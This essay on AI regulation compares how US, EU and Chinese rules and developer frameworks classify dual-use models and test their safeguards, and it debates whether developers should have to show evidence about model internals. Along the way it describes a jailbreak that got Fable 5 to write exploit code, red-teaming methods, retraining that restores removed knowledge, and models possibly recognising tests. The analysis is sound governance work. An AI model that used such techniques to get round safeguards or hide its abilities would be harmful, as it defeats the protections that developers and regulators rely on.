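Filtering dangerous text out of the training data might have done so, since the ability would be missing and not just hidden. But the developer would have had to show that nobody could easily restore it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 17 hours of further training on two processors. The order gave no guidance on whether a model that resists that much training, but might not resist ten times more, is "easily modified".

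Officials also needed a test that companies could apply before anyone had measured a model's abilities. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. It would take 100,000 processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 12 days to do 10²⁶ operations. A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is or how well anyone understands its workings.

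Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the definition lost its legal force.

### The 2025 export rule on weights

A few days earlier, BIS had published a rule on the spread of advanced AI that put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for businesses based in closely allied countries.

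The rule did not cover published weights. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This makes sense if the aim is to limit uplift, because a foreign army that can download a strong model gains little from a weaker one, so blocking the weaker one barely changes p₁ − p₀. As open-weight models improved, fewer closed models would have needed licences.

Companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced two days beforehand that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis from June, still refers to a policy of non-enforcement. No general US export control on model weights appears to have replaced the rule by late 2026. Separate controls cover the advanced chips used to train and run models.

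### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and others 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

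- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the general public may wait longer.

The order has no size or computing threshold, and this section of it does not mention biology. A model that gave a lot of help with pathogens but little with hacking would therefore not be covered. The text also has no equivalent of the 2023 sentence about safeguards. Government testers can still measure ability separately from safeguards in practice. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that AI companies give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, versions of their models with reduced guardrails, and that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations.

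Section 3 also ends with a clause that bars using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. According to Just Security, a draft that Trump withdrew in May had no such clause and allowed 90 days for review instead of 30.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after signing the order, the government used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anyway. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The letter covered foreign persons in every country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

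One legal ground for the letter was a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the technology. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, names China and Russia among the countries that worried officials.

Mayer Brown's lawyers call the letter novel in two ways. The 2025 rule covered a model's weights, whereas the letter appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with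 staff in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

#### Safeguards and the decision to lift the controls

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no more help than tools already on the market. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

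The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The controls on both models ended on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion, and DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks.

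Safeguards therefore seem to have affected a US decision about a model's availability, which the 2023 definition would not have allowed. The weights in June were the same before and after the controls, and the changes that Anthropic and the officials described were mostly in classifiers, vetting and commitments. The June approach suits a service whose operator can keep its classifiers switched on, but the 2023 approach is better for weights that someone might steal or download. The test in June was whether the model still gave the answer, and nobody appears to have asked Anthropic to explain what happened inside the model to make the jailbreak work.

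Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first is close to uplift, so even this way of judging safeguards depends partly on measuring ability.

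### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August 2026, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On 26 June, before the framework was finished, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration approved in July.

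Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing under another name. He reasons that a company that has seen Anthropic lose access to its own market for more than two weeks will not feel free to refuse a request. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-5.6 a short-term step, but it had planned an open launch, so the case fits Conner's argument better than the idea of a purely voluntary scheme.

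Outsiders cannot check the framework. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over its secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covers was unclear.

The threshold is secret, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests. Secrecy also has an advantage, because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret and publishing a simple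 criterion, such as an amount of computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

The government has since added a task force to coordinate AI policy and a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and audits. The accord's deadlines run to the end of January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The accord does not change the definition of a covered model.

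### The EU and China

Separate EU regulations cover dual-use exports and AI. The EU's dual-use list covers advanced computing chips, but the version that took effect in November 2025 has no category for general AI models or their weights. A model could still need an export licence if it was designed for a listed military or surveillance purpose, or if the authorities told the exporter that it might be used in a weapons programme.

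The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It nevertheless covers much of what the 2023 US definition covered, under the name "systemic risk". A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure. The Act's introductory text mentions models that make weapons easier to develop or help with cyberattacks. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

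China also divides its controls between two lists. Its Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations that took effect in December 2024 cover goods, technology and services with both civil and military uses, and the accompanying unified list does not cover language models as a class. A separate catalogue restricts the export of certain techniques. In 2020 officials added technology for recommending personalised content, which complicated any sale of TikTok's algorithm. Exporting a model might therefore require permission because of a technique it contains, regardless of how much harm it could do.

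China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern services for the Chinese public and the content they produce. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, deals more directly with dual use. It lists the misuse of dual-use technology as a risk and recommends that developers keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. It also recommends that they make the internal structure and reasoning of AI systems easier to explain, which few such documents do. The framework is not binding, and it gives no test for whether an explanation is good enough.

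### Measuring ability instead of understanding

The US and EU measures control AI models for different reasons, almost none of which concern how well people understand the models.

| Measure | What decides whether a model counts | Open-weight models | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Size and dangerous ability, even behind safeguards | Included | Revoked in January 2025 |
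| US export rule, January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with weights unpublished | Exempt | Not enforced |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Included if they pose systemic risk | In force |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Score on classified cyber tests | Voluntary review before release, no limits afterwards | In force, framework unpublished |
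| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use two named models | Not at issue | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |

The June letter is the main exception on safeguards, and China's framework is an exception on understanding. The computing thresholds are a partial exception, because they are a proxy for ability and do not measure it.

The two older meanings of dual-use conflict for open-weight models. Export law stops applying at publication, because a licence has no effect on something everyone has. But after publication, the developer can no longer do anything about misuse. Rules for open-weight models can therefore do the most before release, yet no current US measure lets officials stop a release simply because the weights would be public. Axios reports that the 2026 framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released. A source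 told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

#### The case for asking about ability

An official can give a model a hundred hacking tasks, count how many it completes and have someone else repeat the test. No comparable test exists for how well a company understands its model, because researchers still disagree about what would count as a full explanation of one. A company told to demonstrate its understanding might produce a confident report that the official couldn't score.

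How well people understand an AI system is also a poor guide to who can do harm with it, as the contrast between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. A foreign intelligence service that wants a model for hacking cares about what the model can do.

Drug approval is a precedent. US regulators can approve a drug even if nobody knows how it works, as long as there is evidence that it is safe and effective. Just Security notes that the comparison has limits, because scientists who test a drug at least know its formula, whereas an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters.

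#### The case against

Tests measure ability less well than this argument implies. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 100 attempts. This result covers only one task in one wording, and even for that task the model's true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even if the rate were one in 1,000, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

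A threshold that depends on such tests can therefore miss a dangerous model. Internal evidence that a model contains information that its answers don't reveal could help, and regulators could act on it by testing the model more thoroughly, even without a full explanation.

The 2023 wording is harder to apply, because an official deciding whether a model "could be easily modified to exhibit" an ability has to know whether the ability is absent or suppressed. The usual test is to try to restore the ability, but this cannot settle the question. A reliable way to tell from the model's internals would make the judgement much firmer, which would be especially useful before a company releases weights that it cannot recall. Nobody has such a method yet, which is a reason not to write one into law.

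A rule that ignores how well companies understand their AI systems also gives them no reason to improve that understanding. This effect is hard to measure, because the companies with the best probes built them to save computing power and catch attackers, without any law requiring it.

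## What rules and company policies ask developers to show

Governments decide which AI models to regulate mostly by measuring ability or computing power, but they could still ask how well a developer understands its model's workings later, when the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Eight frameworks cover most of what leading developers must do, or have promised to do, about misuse.

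Three of the eight rules and policies are laws: the EU's AI Act, with a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply; California's SB 53, from 2025; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two are voluntary schemes from the US government: NIST's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The last three are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

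| Framework | What triggers its duties | Evidence it wants about safeguards | Knowledge of a model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft (voluntary) | The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model | Results of attempts to break the safeguards, and an estimate of the remaining risk | Absent from its objectives and its example safeguards |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Adversarial tests, and safeguards that hold up under attack | No explanation required; evaluators may need activations |
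| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | Not mentioned |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Absent from the announced terms |
| Anthropic policy | Dangerous abilities, with regular risk reports | Mainly classifiers and attempts to break them | Used when assessing misalignment |
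| OpenAI framework | "High" or "Critical" ability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Probes serve as monitors, mainly of the model's own conduct |
| Google DeepMind framework | Set levels of dangerous ability | A written safety argument, supported by red-teaming | Not among its example safeguards against misuse |

No framework in the table requires developers to explain how a model works before releasing it. The frameworks differ considerably in how hard a developer has to try to show that its own safeguards don't work.

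### Testing safeguards under the NIST draft

NIST's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, wrote the most detailed public guidelines. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Trump revoked the executive order behind the draft five days after its release, and no final version appears to have followed. Following the draft is therefore voluntary.

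The draft is about "marginal risk", the additional risk a model introduces. This is close to uplift in the formula for misuse risk. Under the draft, developers should compare a model with the tools malicious people already have, including other AI models, and estimate how many such people there are and what physical obstacles they face.

NIST recommends testing safeguards by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard as an attacker would. The team gets a defined goal, such as extracting usable instructions for a dangerous task or for a safe substitute task that is no harder. NIST advises choosing members who have relevant expertise and no incentive to fail, and comparing their time and money with a real attacker's. If the attackers have more, the developer should compensate, for instance by splitting a complex task into pieces for the team or giving it additional access to the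 model.

One recommendation is that the testers have at least as much information about the system as an attacker would, and that the developer record anything it withheld about the safeguards' design. This is a milder form of Kerckhoffs's principle. Another is that the developer consider every level of access a misuser might have, from typing prompts to holding the weights, and find the lowest level at which the testers succeed. For an open-weight model, that means letting the testers alter the model, because the developer would learn very little about misusers who can retrain it by testing it only with prompts.

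The developer then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, limit its release or delay it. The draft suggests leaving a margin of safety, since misusers will keep learning after the release. For example, if a developer's testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, someone may later find a quicker one.

All of these requirements concern whether a safeguard works. The draft's examples include filtered training data, refusal training, unlearning and misuse classifiers, and a developer can test each of these without being able to explain why it works. The draft leaves the choice of evidence open, so evidence about a system's internal workings could still help a developer justify its decision, but producing it brings no specific benefit.

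According to the draft, few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues wanted developers of the most capable models to write a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also pointed out that the draft loosely defined which models it covered. By their estimate, at least 180 public models already met its criteria for size and training method, though they thought few if any posed serious risks.

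### The EU's Code of Practice

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's requirement about interpretation applies to other systems, which it calls "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. A user can do that with good instructions and a confidence score, without anyone examining the model's internal workings.

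The Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting the general duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, assess the model against that level and report to the EU's AI Office. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies with people. Safeguards have to withstand attacks, and the chapter lists jailbreaks and further training among those to consider.

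Its example safeguards include techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, and methods for seeing into a model's written reasoning. Reading this text, which the model produces on the way to an answer, is different from reading its activations, and the text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Proving a quantitative guarantee for a large model would probably require the near-complete explanation that ambitious interpretability research aims for. But such a guarantee is only one of the listed options, and developers can comply by using filters and refusals instead.

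The nearest thing to a clause on internals is in an appendix, which says that the people who run the evaluations should have adequate access to the model. This can include access to its activations where appropriate. Evaluators can cite the clause when they ask to see inside a model, though the developer has some room to say that a particular test doesn't need it. Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find anyone qualified or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

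### Two state laws and an accord

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on public disclosure. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The catastrophic risks covered include expert-level help with weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately.

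California's law also sets a baseline for uplift. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people could find it in much the same form from a source that isn't a foundation model. The baseline p₀ therefore includes libraries and the internet but not other foundation models. The NIST draft would count existing models among the alternatives, so a developer that copies a competitor's dangerous ability could report little marginal risk under the draft but not under California's law. California's rule seems better for preventing a gradual rise in risk in which each company justifies its model by pointing to the previous company's.

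New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would have had to argue that their safeguards were good enough, and some might have used evidence about the model's internal workings to do so. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to California's, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

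Such laws have already changed what companies write. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. This framework depends on the computing thresholds in those laws, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

The White House accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it. An auditor could in principle ask what a company knows about its model's internals. But auditors usually check whether a company follows its stated procedures, which would reveal failures to follow them, as has already happened at Anthropic, rather than gaps in what the company knows about its model.

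### Public money for interpretability research

The US government's clearest statement on interpretability is in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a plan for spending and research. It includes an item on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" because "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and the armed forces and others can't easily rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The item addresses misuse by outsiders only indirectly, through the work on robustness.

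The plan recommended that the defence research agency DARPA lead a programme on the three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed that the next national research strategy prioritise them, and that agencies organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses. It set no budget or deadline for these recommendations, and progress since then is hard to trace in public. The administration's main measure on frontier models after the plan, the June 2026 executive order, concerns tests of cyber ability.

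In the same month as the American plan, Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million whose subjects include interpretability. The fund is small compared with what a large developer spends on computing, but it can pay for work that companies have no commercial reason to do, such as checking one another's claims.

### How three companies decide that misuse risk is acceptable

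#### Anthropic

Anthropic relies on classifiers to guard against its most dangerous category of misuse, help with chemical and biological weapons. Some classifiers screen exchanges as they happen and can block them. More powerful ones search the records afterwards for jailbreaks. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, so whether the safeguards are good enough depends mainly on how long skilled people take to find one.

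Anthropic's classifiers now include a probe, so evidence from inside the model does enter the decision, but testers can count the probe's mistakes as they would any other detector's. Interpretability research has a different role. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "Exploratory interpretability investigations" in its section on misalignment, which covers what a model might do on its own.

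Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, treats misalignment in the same detail. It makes numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then lists possible problems with them. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Evidence from inside the models can help determine how often they do, as the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, and the answer would matter just as much for tests of biological ability.

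The same report revealed a failure that no study of the model would have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated the models' replies. Many of the firms that hired the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

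Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review all the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own staff and 378 from deliberate safety tests. People read the remaining 62, along with a sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly worrying misuse beyond a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on one model's ability to spot what the original filters would have caught. Anthropic also said that what it had found made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about.

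Red-teaming had measured how well the classifiers worked when they were running, so its results did not apply to the 133 million exchanges in which they were not. An auditor who sent a few forbidden test questions through each platform would have noticed the failure in an afternoon. The routine procedural checks in the White House accord may therefore be more useful against this kind of failure than any evidence about activations.

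In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) welcomed how much Anthropic disclosed. He noted that the company's core threat models do not include cyberattacks, and that the trust that can request an outside review had not done so.

#### OpenAI

Under the OpenAI framework, a model that reaches "High" ability in a dangerous area cannot be released until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model needs such safeguards during development too. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI was looking to revise the framework in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

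OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave, confining it to restricted environments, blocking harmful actions, and monitoring. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the layers together are enough. A year earlier, the company had likewise said of cyber misuse that developers "cannot rely on any single category of safeguards" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk*, 2025). SC Media reports that OpenAI's measures then were blocking outputs, sending prompts to less capable models and closing accounts, while outside red teams looked for gaps.

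Judging layers in combination is harder than it sounds. Suppose refusals miss 20% of misuse attempts, a classifier misses 10%, and account checks miss 30%. If the three fail independently, the share that gets through is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%

But a disguise that gets a request past the model's refusals may well get it past the classifier too. If half of the attempts that get past the refusals also get past the classifier, the share rises to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%, five times as many. A company that tests each layer separately would miss the difference. Knowing why each layer fails would help to predict such overlaps, for example if the refusals and the classifier both depend on the same alarming words. Testing the layers together also reveals overlaps, even if no one knows why each layer fails. Cunningham and colleagues found this way that their probe and classifier tended to make different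 mistakes.

OpenAI uses activations mostly to monitor the model's own conduct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring, including the automated investigators behind the probes, adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give low-skilled people significant help with weapons of mass casualty. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff build safeguards, which may include further training, account monitoring, jailbreak detection and user verification. They test the safeguards, partly by red-teaming, and write a safety case. The company releases the model widely only if a governance body finds the case adequate.

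Of the three companies, Google has published the most about the error rates of a deployed type of misuse probe. Such figures would fit naturally in a safety case, next to the red team's results, but the framework doesn't specify how much weight to give them. Because the probes often miss disguised attacks, they would support a safety case only as one part of a larger system.

### Whether to require evidence from inside a model

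People who want developers to produce internal evidence argue that behavioural tests can make a weak safeguard look strong. For example, two companies might each release an open-weight model and claim it has no dangerous knowledge of virology, where one filtered its training data and the other used RMU after training. If both models fail every virology question, a regulator who only asks questions would approve both. But if the experiments on filtering and unlearning are a guide, the second model would regain the knowledge after a little further training, while the first would need much more.

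The example is a good argument for letting evaluators alter a model's weights, but a weaker one for interpretability, because the evaluator finds the difference by retraining the model and testing it again. Similarly, Wang and colleagues tested probes on rewritten questions and found that the probes had learned a style of phrasing. Both results relied on access the public doesn't have, and neither required an explanation of the mechanism.

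Dario Amodei has argued more forcefully than most executives for interpretability, but he opposed making it compulsory. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to know what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which were taking more care. Anthropic's June proposals for legislation (2026) were similar. They would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to an agency with power to act. Companies could meet these requirements with behavioural tests, without using interpretability.

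The objection that the methods are immature has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its answers don't reveal. An internal test detects such an ability 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5%

If the test raises an alarm, the chance rises to 25%, so an alarm is worth following up with more testing. A clean result is a poor reason to release a model that would otherwise have been held back, but it is the result a company facing a legal requirement would want to file. These error rates are invented, and nobody would know the real ones for a really new kind of concealment.

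Treating these requirements as a formality would make matters worse. If a model has a hidden ability and a company tries five independent methods that each miss it 40% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that at least one method finds nothing (1 − 0.6⁵). A company that reported only that result would satisfy the rule and mislead the regulator without stating anything false. Requiring companies to name their methods in advance and report every result would remove most of the advantage of choosing which result to report. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state which parts of a model they examined, which would help for the same reason.

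Safety cases may avoid the dispute, since a developer could include internal evidence and a reviewer could decide how much it proves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge at each level. The proposal concerns training and the model's own behaviour, but the difficulty is at least as great for misuse, where an opponent is looking for flaws in the argument.

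Present evidence supports the critics on mandatory interpretability results and the proponents on access. A rule could count evidence from a model's internals when it reveals a problem, and never accept it in place of red-teaming. This would avoid most of the harm critics fear, but it would do little to reward companies for looking, since anything they found could only count against them.

### What outside evaluators would need to see

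*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts will miss weaknesses, and calls for two further kinds of access. "White-box" access lets auditors examine the model's weights and activations, use them to search for stronger attacks, and train the model further to see what it can do. "Outside-the-box" access lets them see the developer's training methods, documentation and internal test results.

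The kind of access decides which claims about misuse an evaluator can check:

- Prompts alone are enough to look for jailbreaks and to measure how often the whole system blocks harmless requests.
- A version with the safeguards removed shows what the model can do for someone who gets past them. CAISI already receives models with reduced guardrails.
- Activations let the evaluator test a misuse probe on new attacks, and check whether a model holds information that its answers don't show.
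- Permission to train the model further lets the evaluator see how easily removed knowledge or refusals come back.
- Records of how the service operates would show whether the safeguards are switched on.

Outside reviews have so far tended to rely on documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the research organisation METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The section it reviewed was about AI systems automating research, not misuse. A reviewer can use such material to look for gaps in an argument, but would need the activations themselves to check a claim about what a probe detects.

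Companies reasonably object to handing over weights, since each copy is another that could be stolen, and a thief would get the model without its filters. Casper's group suggested that evaluators could work without a copy, either by sending their analysis to run on the developer's computers and getting back only the results, or by working on site in a secured room. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors handle confidential information under similar arrangements. For an open-weight model, the objection no longer applies after release, and the main difficulty is giving evaluators access before then.

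Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request access to a general-purpose model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to support independent assessments. To make use of deeper access, an agency would need staff who can build a probe and retrain a model, and few people outside the companies that make models of this size have done both at that scale.
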